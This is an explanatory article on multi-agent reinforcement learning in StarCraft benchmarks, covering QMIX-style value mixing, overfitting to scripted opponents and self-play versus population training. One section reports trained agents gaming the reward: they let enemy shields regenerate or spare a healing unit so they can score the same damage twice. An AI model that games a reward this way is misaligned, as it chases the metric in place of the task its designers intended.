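QMIX also uses the full state, which VDN ignores. Small separate networks, called hypernetworks, take the state and output the mixing network's weights and biases. If one marine is far from the fight, for example, the hypernetworks can give its utility a weight near zero. QMIX doesn't feed the state into the mixing network along with the utilities because monotonicity would then apply to the state too, and the joint value could never fall as the enemy's hit points rise, even though it should.

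Rashid and colleagues checked that QMIX's advantage over VDN wasn't specific to their example. They generated random payoff tables for two to four agents with two to four actions each, always with 10 as the highest reward. QMIX's estimate of the highest value was much closer to 10 than VDN's.

### The training loop

A recurrent network computes each agent's utilities from the agent's current observation, its last action and a memory of earlier steps. The agents normally share one set of network parameters, with an extra input that identifies each agent. In their 3m experiments in competitive SMAC, Leroy and colleagues trained QMIX as follows.

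1. The team plays a battle, in which each marine explores with probability ε.
2. The program stores the whole battle in a replay buffer, which holds the latest 5,000. It keeps whole battles because a recurrent network has to learn from sequences.
3. After every eight battles, it draws 32 stored battles at random. For each step in them, it computes the utilities of the actions that the marines took and mixes them into a joint value.
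4. It computes a target for each step from the reward and the next step's best joint value.
5. It adjusts the agent networks and the hypernetworks together to shrink the gap between joint value and target.

Step 5 minimises the squared gap, added up over all the stored steps in the batch:

loss = Σ ( y − Q_tot(τ, u, s; θ) )², where y = r + γ · max Q_tot(τ′, u′, s′; θ⁻)

θ stands for all the parameters being trained, and θ⁻ for an older copy of them, called the target network. Without the copy, every correction to the joint value would immediately shift the target as well, and the estimates could keep rising in a feedback loop. Leroy and colleagues refreshed the copy every 200 battles. Consecutive steps of one battle look much alike, so the program trains on random draws from the thousands of battles in the replay buffer, which gives it more varied data and lets it use each battle many times.

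After training, the mixing network and the hypernetworks are no longer needed. The marines keep only their own recurrent networks, which don't require the state.

### What monotonic mixing cannot represent

Monotonicity limits which team values a method can represent. If agent 1's utility is higher for action B than for action A, the team value must be at least as high for B as for A, whatever agent 2 does. Any game in which one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same moment breaks this rule. In focus fire, for example, two marines each choose between two enemies that each need two more hits to die, and the better target is whichever one the teammate is shooting at.

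QMIX's monotonicity constraint often does only limited harm. Rashid and colleagues changed the reward for (A, A) in the two-action game from 0 to 2, so that A became the better reply to A. QMIX can't represent the new rewards exactly, but the best monotonic approximation still ranks (B, B) highest. In SMAC, agents can also observe the last action of any teammate in sight, so by the second volley a marine can see whom a teammate has just shot at and join in, and the two no longer have to choose a target simultaneously.

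Son and colleagues constructed a game in which the damage is complete. Two agents have three actions each, and A is the risky one:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

No assignment of utilities lets the mixing network match the true rewards. If agent 1's utility for A is at least as high as for B, the network has to give (A, B) at least as high a value as (B, B), but the true rewards are −12 and 0. If the utility for A is lower, the network has to give (B, A) at least as high a value as (A, A), but the true rewards are −12 and 8.

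After 20,000 steps of purely random play, QMIX valued all five joint actions that include A at −8.08 and the other four at roughly 0. The average reward of those five is (8 − 4 × 12) / 5 = −8, and QMIX gives them all about that value because it can't separate the one good joint action from the four bad ones. Both agents then avoid A, and the team gets 0 instead of 8. VDN did no better, giving the best joint action the lowest value of all nine.

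Monotonicity causes this failure. IGM is easy to satisfy here, because both agents only need to give A their highest utility. Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, finds that solution by learning an unrestricted joint value and then fitting a sum of utilities that equals it at the best joint action and doesn't fall below it elsewhere. In practice, QTRAN can only enforce these requirements approximately, and newer methods often outperform it, according to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

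Son and colleagues got similar behaviour outside the matrix game, in a pursuit game. Two or more predators that catch a prey together earn 1 point, but the team gets a penalty if a predator catches one alone. With four predators and the heavier penalties, VDN and QMIX teams learned to run away from the prey.

Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) proved in *MAVEN* that in some games of this type, exploring more within a fixed training budget makes QMIX less likely to find the best joint action. Averaging agent 1's reward over agent 2's behaviour in the 8 and −12 game shows roughly why. If agent 2 plays at random, A earns (8 − 12 − 12) / 3 = −5.3 on average and B earns −4, so agent 1 prefers B. If agent 2 nearly always plays A and explores 5% of the time, A earns about 7.3 and B about −11.6, so agent 1 prefers A. The more a teammate explores, the worse the risky action looks. A team can also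 get stuck on B, because once agent 2 has settled on it, agent 1 loses almost 12 points by playing A.

Partial observability is another limit. A marine ranks its actions based on what it has seen, so its ranking may be wrong for the true state, for instance when an enemy is just out of sight. The hypernetworks receive information about that enemy during training, but they can't reverse the marine's ranking because that would require a negative weight.

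### MAVEN, QVMix and later methods

To escape a pattern like both agents playing B, the team has to try something different together and persist with it, which independent random moves rarely achieve. MAVEN, which Mahajan and colleagues built on QMIX, makes the team explore jointly. At the start of each battle, a separate network takes the initial state and a random number and outputs a latent variable z, which stays fixed until the battle ends. Because z changes the last layer of every agent's network, each z gives the team a different set of utilities and therefore a different way of playing.

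Training has three parts. With z held fixed, the agents learn by minimising QMIX's loss. The network that chooses z learns from the total reward of each battle. A third term rewards the team when another network can infer z from the course of the battle, because otherwise all values of z could end up producing the same behaviour.

Mahajan and colleagues tested the idea on a ten-step game that starts with a choice like the one in the matrix above. The agents get the full reward only if both keep to a different plan until the end. QMIX got stuck at 10 points, while MAVEN reached the best possible score of 13.

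MAVEN keeps drawing a z for each battle after training, so the team has something like the shared coin of the previous section. However, Rashid and colleagues observe that this requires the agents to see the initial state and communicate at the first step. The network that chooses z also learns only to maximise reward, so its training does not encourage unpredictability. Against a fixed script, it should come to favour whichever z wins most.

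QVMix addresses a different weakness, the maximum in the Q-learning target. Suppose three actions are all worth 3.0, but a network estimates them at 2.8, 3.0 and 3.3. The maximum is 3.3, and the update copies this error into the estimate for the previous step. The bias is systematic because the maximum favours overestimates. In a team, every agent takes its own maximum, and with a monotonic mixer, an agent's overestimate can only raise the team's estimated value.

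Leroy, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *QVMix and QVMix-Max*, train a second network of the same shape alongside QMIX. It estimates the state value V, which is the return to expect from a situation without specifying the next action. Both networks then learn from the same target:

y = r + γ · V(s′)

QVMix's target for V contains no maximum over actions. Experiments in the QVMix paper suggested that QVMix overestimates less than the other methods, and the paper gives this as the likely reason for its good results. Without a maximum, however, V describes the return that followed from the play stored in the replay buffer, including exploratory moves and moves by earlier versions of the team.

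Two later methods address the limits of monotonic mixing. QPLEX (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) splits every value into a state value and an advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative or zero for the others. It then multiplies the agents' advantages by positive weights that depend on the whole joint action, which lets it represent every joint value that satisfies IGM, including the 8 and −12 matrix. Jo, Lee and Han (2026) introduce S2Q in *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. S2Q also tracks the second-best and third-best joint actions, by training extra copies of the value function that give lower values to the actions already found. When they changed the rewards of a matrix game after training so that the third-best joint action became the best, S2Q switched to it and QMIX did not.

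Policy-gradient methods such as MAPPO, which Schäfer and colleagues count among the strong baselines, directly adjust the probability of each action instead of ranking actions by value. A later section compares how all these methods perform in battles.

### When the opponent learns too

All the methods above assume an opponent that does not learn. Leroy and colleagues applied unmodified QMIX, MAVEN and QVMix to teams that trained against other learning teams. They updated the networks on battles stored in the buffer, regardless of which opponent each battle was against.

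The stored data remains valid as teammates keep learning. Each record contains the state, the actions of all three marines, the reward and the next state. Even if the marines' policies have changed since, that joint action in that state still led to that result, and the joint value takes the whole joint action as its input. This is the main reason the moving target affects QMIX less than independent Q-learning.

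The record is no longer reliable if the opponent has changed. The next state depended on the opposing team's actions too, and the joint value doesn't take those into account. Say that the buffer contains battles against successive versions σ₁, σ₂, … of the opponent, and that a share wₖ of the stored visits to state s with joint action u came from version k. Learning then proceeds as if the environment were

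P_buffer(s′ | s, u) = Σₖ wₖ · P_σₖ(s′ | s, u)

This is the environment of a mixed opponent that nobody is playing. Most of its versions no longer exist.

The invented plans from the previous section illustrate the delay. Plan A suits an opponent that shoots the nearest unit, and plan B suits one that shoots the weakest. Suppose the opponent has always shot the nearest unit and suddenly switches to the weakest. When a fifth of the buffer is new, the buffer matches the 80/20 mix, in which plan A's estimated win rate is still far higher, so the team keeps using A and wins only 30% of its battles. Plan B's estimate catches up only when half the buffer is new. With a buffer of 5,000 battles, that takes 2,500 battles, or up to 250,000 steps on 3m, out of the 10 million that each team trained for. It takes longer if the team has reduced exploration in the meantime, because the buffer then contains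 few recent attempts at plan B.

A real opponent changes gradually, so the lag is smaller, but it lasts as long as both sides are learning. QVMix may be affected by it more than QMIX because QVMix's target uses V, which averages over both teams' past play, while the maximum in QMIX's target at least reflects the team's current preferences. This is a conjecture from how the two methods work, and the published experiments don't isolate the effect.

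A smaller buffer would discard data from old opponents sooner, but the remaining data would be less varied. Rashid and colleagues mention 2017 work by Foerster and colleagues that partly reduces the problem for independent learners. A more thorough fix would be to make the opponent's joint action an input too, as Littman's minimax-Q does for two players. The stored transitions would then stay valid, but 3m would have 262,144 action combinations to value in each state, and the target would still need an assumption about the opponent's next move.

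The mixing network doesn't help the team tell opponents apart either. Its inputs are the utilities and the state, which in SMAC includes positions, hit points and the team's own last actions. Two opponents with opposite targeting rules can produce the same state, and the hypernetworks then output the same weights for both. Information about which opponent the team faces can come only from each marine's recurrent memory of what it has seen, and the marine has only that memory to act on during play.

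A learning opponent also undermines the reason for picking the highest-valued action. Rashid and colleagues justify this choice by noting that at least one optimal policy is deterministic when the environment is not adversarial. That condition holds against a script that never adapts, but not against an opponent that learns from the team's habits.

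## Why does a team trained against one fixed opponent fail against others?

Most published results for QMIX and similar methods come from battles against SMAC's standard opponent. Samvelyan and colleagues described it as the game's built-in AI, which follows handcrafted rules. Each map file contains a short script that orders all enemy units to attack-move to the learning team's starting point. They attack whatever they meet on the way and then guard the spot. According to Deng and colleagues, each unit favors the nearest target in sight, but a priority score called a hate value also affects its choice. Because the scores change during the fight, units keep switching targets.

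SMAC also has a difficulty setting for the built-in AI, and most papers use level 7, "very difficult". *SMAClite* questioned whether the setting had any effect, because the enemy's behaviour looked so simple. It compared battles on three maps, using agents that acted at random and a fixed random seed, and changed only the difficulty level. The rewards were identical to at least ten decimal places. Removing the computer player, so that nobody commanded the enemy units, did not change the battles either. *SMAClite* concluded that the enemy units receive only the script's single command and no orders from the built-in AI.

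The later paper *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) reports a result that doesn't fit the SMAClite test. When teams were trained from scratch against levels 5 and 7 on several maps, level 5 was clearly harder, so a higher level doesn't reliably mean a better opponent. The level may matter on maps outside the SMAClite test, or in situations that random agents never reach.

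### Habits that work against the standard script

An enemy that always marches to the same place is easy to exploit. Deng and colleagues found that enemy units sometimes reach their destination without meeting anyone and get stuck there, so a team can hide until this happens and then attack them one at a time. Many trained teams win this way on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the enemy has one more zealot than the learning team.

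Another exploit uses the target switching. In 2m_vs_1z, two marines face a zealot, which has to get close to do damage. The zealot goes after whichever marine is shooting at it, so the marines take turns shooting and the zealot runs back and forth between them.

Teams also exploit the reward. SMAC gives points for damage, and some units recover during a battle. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes agents that could have killed enemy units but let their shields regenerate so that they could earn points for the same damage again. Similarly, on SMAClite's version of the map MMM2, where both sides have a medivac (a healing aircraft), one team killed the enemy medivac last and sometimes stopped shooting to let it heal other units. The team's average return was 24.6 on a scale meant to have a maximum of 20. Sparing an enemy to earn more points is safe only if the enemy can't use the extra time to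 win.

### The SMAC-HARD test

To measure how much these habits matter, Deng and colleagues kept the maps but replaced the opponent with new scripts written by language models. One model planned a strategy for each side, others turned the plans into code, and another studied the simulated battles and suggested improvements. Once both sides' win rates had settled, the researchers kept the script as an opponent. By default, every script is equally likely to be drawn for a battle.

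In a "black-box" test, teams were trained for 10 million steps on ordinary SMAC, then frozen and run against the new scripts. The test covered four learning methods on 23 maps. The scripts had been developed against each other rather than tuned to beat these teams.

On 12 of the 23 maps, the teams trained with QMIX or any of the other three methods won no battles. The QMIX teams won between 1% and 9% of their battles on six more maps, including 1% on 3m. They did better on only five maps, reaching 75% at best, and their average win rate over all 23 maps was about 12%.

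Win rates can exaggerate a loss of skill, because a small disadvantage may decide nearly every battle. Li and colleagues found this when they had learning methods fight each other on 5m_vs_6m. The side with six marines used COMA, the weakest method in their equal battles, and still beat almost every team of five, including the one that used the best method. On eight of the 12 maps where QMIX won no battles, the enemy is either a large swarm or has more units of the same kinds as the learning team. A modest loss of coordination could be enough to lose every battle there. But QMIX also won no battles on 25m and MMM, where the sides are equal.

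### How much of the drop is overfitting?

Deng and colleagues interpret the low win rates as overfitting, meaning that the teams learned tactics that work only against the opponent they trained with. But the new scripts might instead be harder to beat. Deng and colleagues also trained teams directly against the new scripts for 10 million steps, which makes it possible to separate the two explanations. The table compares the results for QMIX. The figures for the standard script come from teams trained for only 2 million steps.

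| Map | Standard script, trained on it | New scripts, trained on the standard one | New scripts, trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 98% | 1% | 99% |
| MMM | 98% | 0% | 99% |
| 25m | 98% | 0% | 78% |
| 10m_vs_11m | 95% | 0% | 68% |
| MMM2 | 79% | 0% | 28% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 42% | 0% | 3% |
| 2m_vs_1z | 99% | 0% | 0% |

On 3m, the same method wins 99% of its battles against the new scripts after training against them. The new scripts are therefore beatable, and the 1% win rate in the black-box test comes from what the team learned, or failed to learn, against the standard script. The same conclusion holds for MMM.

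On 2m_vs_1z, all five methods that Deng and colleagues trained score zero even after training on the new scripts. The black-box result on this map is therefore not evidence of overfitting, because a team that had not overfitted would probably have scored zero too. Replays showed that the map had become so hard because the new zealot keeps chasing one marine, so the marines can no longer take turns being chased. The chased marine has to keep running and shooting with precise timing while the other one fires. This tactic can win in principle, but none of the methods learned it.

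Most maps fall between these two. On 25m, training on the new scripts recovers 78 of the 98 percentage points lost. The remaining 20 could reflect stronger scripts or the difficulty of learning one policy for several scripts at once, which a later section discusses. QMIX won no games on 12 maps in the black-box test. After training on the new scripts, it won between 28% and 99% of games on nine of those maps and 3% or less on the other three. So overfitting explains much of the drop on most maps, but less than the 12 maps without a win would suggest.

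The comparison has two weaknesses. First, training can go wrong even on an easy map. QPLEX teams that trained on the new scripts won nearly every battle on 3m after 2 million steps but only 4% after 10 million. Someone looking only at the final figure would wrongly conclude that the new opponents were unbeatable. Second, the teams in the last column faced the same scripts in training and in the test, so their results show only that those scripts are learnable. These teams might do just as badly as the others against a third set of scripts.

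### When a skill carries over

The black-box results were best on three maps where three stalkers face three, four or five zealots. Stalkers shoot from a distance and move faster than zealots, so they can repeatedly retreat, turn and shoot, a technique called kiting. Deng and colleagues argue that the win rates rise with the number of zealots because the harder maps force teams to learn kiting. Against three zealots, a team can win by standing and shooting, but it then loses to a more careful opponent.

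| Method | Three zealots | Four zealots | Five zealots |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 34% | 75% | 53% |
| QPLEX | 36% | 51% | 86% |
| MAPPO | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| HAPPO | 37% | 0% | 0% |

The claim fits QPLEX and MAPPO, but QMIX's win rate rises and then falls, and HAPPO, another policy-gradient method, never wins against four or five zealots. HAPPO may not have learned to kite, since it was winning only 21% of its battles against the standard script with five zealots after 2 million steps. A team can learn a skill from a hard map only if it learns to win on that map, so the number of zealots alone is a poor predictor.

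The map with five zealots supports the argument better, although Deng and colleagues don't discuss it. The QMIX team trained only on the standard script won 53% of its battles against the new scripts, while the one trained on the new scripts won 34%. For QPLEX, the figures were 86% and 50%. MAPPO showed the opposite, with 54% and 94%. This is the only case in the experiment where training against a single fixed opponent prepared a team well. Perhaps the standard script's zealots made kiting easier to discover, and the skill then worked against the other scripts as well.

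### Why training favours the quirk

Training against a single script looks for a best response to that script, so a team policy's results against other opponents have no effect on whether training selects it. An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that hiding until the enemy gets stuck wins 99% of battles against the standard script and none against a script that searches for the team. Focus fire with well-timed retreats wins 97% against the standard script and 80% against the searching one. Training on the standard script alone prefers hiding, by two percentage points. If a share p of the training battles used the searching script instead, the skilled policy would be better once

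0.97(1 − p) + 0.80p > 0.99(1 − p)

which holds when p is more than about 0.024. One battle in forty would be enough to reverse the preference. A real learner would need more than that, since it has to gather enough experience against the rarer script, but the example shows how little separates the two policies during training.

Training also leaves the team unprepared for unfamiliar situations. Exploration varies the team's own moves, but the enemy still marches to the same point. If another opponent waits at a distance or splits up, the marines' networks receive sequences of observations unlike any in training, and training has not corrected their value estimates for those sequences. A marine may then choose a bad action even if it is easily capable of a sensible one.

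A team's return can drop sharply after small changes to the game, even when the opponent's strategy stays the same. *SMAClite* trained teams in its rebuilt version of the benchmark and tested them, without further training, in the original game. The enemy had the same units and followed the same attack-move order, but some details differed, such as how units avoid collisions and how long an attack takes. The average return fell from 20 to 9 on 3s5z and from 24.6 to 6.7 on MMM2. It stayed high only on bane_vs_bane, where even barely trained teams scored 19. Teams scored better after full training than near its start, so some of their skill transferred. But if differences in timing and movement can cut a team's return by half or more, even a simple new strategy could beat it.

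*TextCraft* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside value-based methods, in language models that play a strategy game using written handbooks. The training opponent determined which counter-tactic went into the handbook, and only some of these tactics worked against other opponents.

### Winning without looking

SMAC's standard battles are so predictable that a team can win many of them without reacting to the enemy. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that observed only their own identity number and the current time step, though the central training algorithm could still use the full state. These agents follow an open-loop policy, meaning their actions don't depend on what happens in the battle. A marine might learn to walk east for six steps and then shoot at enemy 2.

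With MAPPO, the blind teams did as well as ordinary ones on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m they did worse but still won often. Ellis and colleagues then tried QMIX on the maps the blind MAPPO teams hadn't fully solved. Blind teams failed with both methods on only four maps: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

This works because each map has fixed units and starting positions, and the script gives the same order every time. If the team also repeats its actions, the battle unfolds in nearly the same way. In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues tried to predict the joint values of trained QMIX teams from the time step alone. For most of a battle, the error was 5% to 10% of the average value.

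These experiments show that most SMAC maps don't require agents to react, so a team can reach a high win rate without learning how to respond when an enemy does something unexpected. They don't prove that ordinary teams ignore what they see. If every battle goes the same way, the marines observe roughly the same things at each time step, so their values can be predicted from the time step even if the agents use their observations.

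The black-box results are consistent with this. On three maps where blind teams had matched ordinary ones against the standard script, MAPPO teams won few battles against the new scripts, with 12% on 2s3z, 4% on 3s5z and 10% on 1c3s5z. However, MAPPO also won no battles on the four maps where the blind teams failed. Evidently, a team that has to use observations against one opponent doesn't learn from this to use them well against another.

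### What later benchmarks changed

Ellis and colleagues responded with SMACv2, which randomises units and starting positions. Allied units may start opposite enemies in mirrored positions, or in the centre with enemies along the diagonals. Blind teams couldn't learn a good policy on any of its maps. The enemy still follows a fixed script, though.

Recognising an opponent takes memory, but teams can win in many benchmarks without it, so they have little reason to learn to recognise opponents. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without memory in 37 scenarios, including SMAC and SMACv2 maps in SMAX, and found that memory was necessary for high returns in only 43% of them. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) reports a similar conclusion about several common benchmarks. SMAX also usually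 supplies only one opponent, which *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) describes as a hand-written rule that attacks the nearest visible unit.

Other researchers have changed the opponent. Some now test new methods on SMAC-HARD, and *MARPO* (2025) cites overfitting to SMAC's limited opponents as its reason for doing so. Kim and colleagues vary the enemy's script but keep the SMAX map fixed, so that they can more easily trace a drop in win rate to the opponent.

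*HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 12 larger maps based on classical Chinese stratagems, with enemies that react to the team. In one, enemy troops besiege the team's base but hurry home if the team's zealots approach the enemy headquarters, so the zealots can lift the siege without fighting the besiegers head-on. Hong and colleagues tested 21 learning methods, and nearly 80% of the combinations of method and map produced no wins. Even a more demanding script can have a loophole, as one method won 93% of its battles on a map without using the intended stratagem. Each team also faced the same scripted enemy in training and in the test, so HLSMAC measures whether teams can learn a difficult response, not whether they can handle an unfamiliar opponent.

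Li and colleagues used SC2BA to compare training against scripted opponents with training against learned ones. They trained teams with eight methods in each of three ways: against the built-in scripted opponent, against another team that was learning at the same time, and against a mixture of nine fixed opponents. Teams from the second and third groups then fought teams from the first, and on average won more often. Teams that had trained against a learning opponent did slightly better than those that had trained against the mixture. They also used a wider variety of joint actions, which Li and colleagues suggest helped them win. The test is weaker evidence about unknown opponents in general, because every opponent in it had trained against the same simple script and probably shared its blind spots.

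## Does it help to train against itself or within a population of learning teams?

A team can train without a scripted opponent. In self-play, it controls both sides of the battle with its current policy, so its opponent improves exactly as fast as it does. In population training, several teams learn at the same time, and each plays against the others and against itself. Leroy and colleagues compared both methods with training against a script to find out which best prepares a team for opponents that fight in different ways. According to Leroy's doctoral thesis, *Contributions to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the research served a Belgian industrial project on how military units should cooperate.

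Self-play can cycle through the same tactics. Leroy uses rock-paper-scissors to show how this happens between two learners. If one always chooses rock, the other learns to choose paper. The rock player then switches to scissors, the paper player switches to rock, and this can go on forever. A team in self-play can do the same alone. It learns a tactic, then learns to beat that tactic, and gradually forgets how to beat tactics it no longer uses. A population should make this less likely, because its teams will rarely all be at the same point in the cycle. It can still happen, since every team keeps changing and no opponent preserves the old tactics.

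### The three training scenarios

The experiment ran in competitive SMAC. Leroy, Pisane and Ernst explain in *Competitive StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, the page that accompanies their code, that converting an ordinary SMAC map requires using the game's map editor to change the triggers that give the enemy units their orders.

They used two maps, 3m and 3s5z. On 3s5z, a stalker or zealot takes eleven to thirteen hits to kill, compared with eight for a marine, and a wounded unit that escapes can return to the fight once its shield regenerates. Battles on this map last up to 150 steps.

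On each map, Leroy and colleagues trained teams with QMIX, MAVEN and QVMix in three scenarios, keeping the networks and learning settings the same across scenarios.

In the scripted scenario, the opposing units walk to the learning team's starting point and stop there, and they shoot the nearest enemy whenever one is in range. The learning team plays the same number of battles from each of the two starting positions, so it can't specialise in one side of the map.

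In self-play, one team plays both sides and learns from both. In the population scenario, five teams learn by the same method. A team is equally likely to face any of the five, including itself, and equally likely to start on either side.

The script resembles SMAC's standard one, except that its units ignore priority scores, so a team can't make them switch targets by taking turns to shoot. This may be partly why the new script is harder to beat. Leroy and colleagues inferred that it is harder from the better results that earlier papers reported on the same maps against the standard script.

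The scripted team also makes one part of the task easier by walking up to the learning team, which never has to look for a fight. In the other two scenarios, both sides begin untrained and must learn to cross the map before they can learn to fight. Because of this extra difficulty, Leroy and colleagues chose two maps that count as easy in ordinary SMAC.

### What each scenario costs

Leroy and colleagues stopped training once each team had learned from 10 million samples, where a sample is one team's record of one time step. The number of steps the game has to simulate depends on the scenario, because each step yields one sample in a battle against the script, where only one side learns, and two in a battle between two learning sides. The table gives the computing requirements for one method on one map, with ten runs of each scenario.

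| Scenario | Teams per run | Simulated steps per run | Teams in ten runs | Simulated steps in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 1 | 10 million | 10 | 100 million |
| Self-play | 1 | 5 million | 10 | 50 million |
| Population | 5 | 25 million | 50 | 250 million |

With three methods, this makes 210 trained teams and about 1.2 billion simulated steps per map.

The table gives 25 million steps for a population, but Leroy and colleagues say at least 50 million when they describe the experiment. In their results and an appendix, they say that self-play needs five times fewer steps than a population. Self-play takes 5 million, so a population would take 25 million. This also fits the rest of the design, because five teams need 50 million samples in total and each step supplies two. The printed 50 million is probably the number of samples rather than steps.

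A population uses 5 million steps per trained team, the same as self-play, and makes the same number of network updates per team. But someone who wants a single team needs five times as many steps with a population, because one member can't be trained without the other four. The gap in running time can be larger than the gap in steps, because the program updated the five teams' networks one after another, and whenever one of the parallel StarCraft processes crashed, all the others had to wait for it to restart. Leroy and colleagues ran the experiments on several kinds of processor, so their running times can't be compared exactly.

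### How the teams ranked

After training, Leroy and colleagues froze the teams and rated them with the Elo system, best known from chess. Every team starts with 1,000 points. Before a game between teams A and B, their ratings R_A and R_B determine A's expected score:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After the game, team A's rating changes by 10 × (actual score − expected score). Two teams with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, so the winner gains 5 points and the loser drops 5. A team rated 400 points above its opponent should win about ten games for each one it loses.

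For each method and map, the 70 teams trained by that method played 20 games against each other. Leroy and colleagues then repeated the test with the script as an extra player and ran tests with all 210 teams together.

Without the script, the highest-rated teams came from populations in five of the six combinations of method and map. The exception was MAVEN on 3s5z, where the ratings of the three scenarios were closer together. Leroy and colleagues ran that experiment several times but didn't find the reason. Teams trained against the script had the lowest ratings. Self-play teams were in between, with some close to the best population teams and others below the weakest. When all 210 teams played in one test, the scenarios ranked in the same order, although the method with the highest ratings differed between the maps. Population teams made up 50 of the 70 players in each single-method test,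 so they mostly played against each other, a problem that a later section examines.

Population training also gave the most uneven results. Teams from the same population could end up with very different ratings, even though they had the same training partners and the same amount of data. Leroy and colleagues therefore also plotted the top-rated team of each population separately, and concluded that anyone who trains a population needs a selection step at the end. They picked these top teams using the same games they used to report the ratings, which slightly inflates their ratings, whereas a user would have to pick a team before meeting the real opponents.

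The low ratings of the script-trained teams mean different things on the two maps. On 3m, these teams learned to beat the script and did better against it than any other group, but self-play and population teams each won more than 60% of their games against the script-trained teams on average. This is what one would expect from overfitting. The script may have contributed by always moving toward the team, since a team that has never had to find its opponent may not know what to do when the opponent doesn't approach.

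On 3s5z, the script beat every team, and win rates against it stayed near zero for most of training. Towards the end, the teams trained against it with QMIX and QVMix started to win some battles, as did the QVMix population teams. The script-trained teams were still losing to the script after 10 million samples, so they had not overfitted to an opponent they could beat, and they may have been undertrained.

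Leroy and colleagues stress that the ranking of the training scenarios on 3s5z did not change when the script was added to the test. They conclude that the strongest available opponent isn't necessarily the best one to train against if the team must later face several strategies. The unchanged ranking supports this less than it may seem to, because adding the script changed only 20 of each team's 1,400 games. The conclusion also depends on the training budget, which Leroy and colleagues concede may have been too small for this map. With more training, the teams might have learned to beat the script and gained skills that also work against other opponents.

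### Self-play catches up on 3m

To see how the teams reached their final ratings, Leroy and colleagues also saved each team's networks every 200,000 training steps and had the saved versions play 24 games against each team from the other scenarios.

On 3m, population teams beat self-play teams early in training, but their lead then shrank. By the end, self-play teams trained with QMIX or QVMix were winning more of the games between the two groups. On 3s5z, win rates between the two groups fluctuated around 50%, and the population teams finished just ahead.

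The 3m result is compatible with the Elo ratings, in which population teams came out on top, because only the best population teams lead the ratings, while the win rates average over all 50. A few very good teams and many mediocre ones can produce both results. For QMIX and QVMix on 3m, someone picking one team at random, without testing it, would have done slightly better with self-play, which took a fifth of the training.

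Leroy and colleagues suggest that 3m is too simple for the variety of a population to matter much, because there are few distinct ways to win with three marines a side. They expect variety to matter more on complicated maps and take the 3s5z results as a sign of this. But a lead of a few percentage points on one map is weak evidence, particularly since MAVEN did not follow the pattern there.

### Why a population might help

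Leroy and colleagues' main explanation is that early in training, when teams that don't meet earn no reward, a team that faces several partners is more likely to have battles in which opposing agents run into each other.

Suppose one of the five teams learns to advance while the other four still wander near their starting points. Each of those four then fights the advancing team in about a fifth of its battles. In self-play, a team that stays near its starting point faces a copy that does the same, so it depends on random moves to bring the two sides together, and these become rare as exploration declines. A self-play team that has had few fights by then could lag behind for a long time, which may be why some self-play teams had such low ratings.

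This explanation fits the 3m results well. A head start in finding the enemy should wear off once every team has learned to cross the map, and the population teams' lead did wear off.

Leroy and colleagues' other explanation is that a team trained in a population meets more strategies, so it learns responses that work against more opponents. They didn't measure how varied the strategies were. The five teams learned by the same method with the same settings on the same map, and may have ended up fighting in much the same way. So it is uncertain whether population teams did better because they had met more kinds of opponent.

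Two simpler explanations also fit the ratings. One is that the population teams learned from more varied experience. Every team learned from 10 million samples, but a self-play team learns from both sides of each battle, so its samples come from only 5 million simulated steps. A population team is on both sides only when it happens to play itself, so its samples come from 8 to 9 million different steps. Its opponents have also learned from data of their own. These advantages could make a difference even if the five teams all fought in the same style.

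The difference in total training steps is a bigger imbalance. With the 25 million steps that a population uses, a self-play team could learn from 50 million samples instead of 10 million. On 3m, self-play was still improving when training stopped, and Leroy and colleagues thought that longer training would bring it level with the population. With the same number of simulated steps as the population, self-play might have come out ahead on that map. On 3s5z, there is no similar trend to extrapolate from.

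The other simple explanation is selection. The best of five teams will usually be better than a typical one, even if population training does nothing for the average. Suppose that both scenarios produced teams with the same average rating, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 points. The best of five independent teams would then be about 58 points above the average, with an expected score of 0.58 against an average team. These numbers are invented, and teams from one population are not independent, but the example shows how selection alone can produce a lead.

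Selection can't fully explain the population teams' success, because in most of the tests they did well as a group, before anyone had picked out the best. But it does affect the comparison a user would care about, between one carefully chosen population team and one self-play team. Five separate self-play runs take 25 million steps in total, as a population does, and also give five teams to choose from. Leroy and colleagues had ten self-play teams for each method, enough for two groups of five, and could have compared the best team in each group with the best team in each population, but they did not report this comparison.

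The experiment supports only the claim that, when each team learns from the same number of samples, population training produces the best teams in most cases on these two maps. It does not separate the effects of varied opponents, more distinct battles, easier early encounters and the chance to choose among five teams.

Leroy and colleagues proposed repeating the comparison on more complex maps and in battles with unequal sides. They also suggested changing how varied the population is by adding the script to it, letting teams play older versions of each other, varying the number of teams or mixing learning methods. The most direct test of their explanation would be their proposed study of how the teams behave, which would look at why some rate higher and how much the strategies within one population differ.

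### Later comparisons

Nobody seems to have repeated the full three-way comparison. The thesis contains a chapter on it, but Leroy describes the chapter as adapted from the 2022 paper, so it isn't independent evidence.

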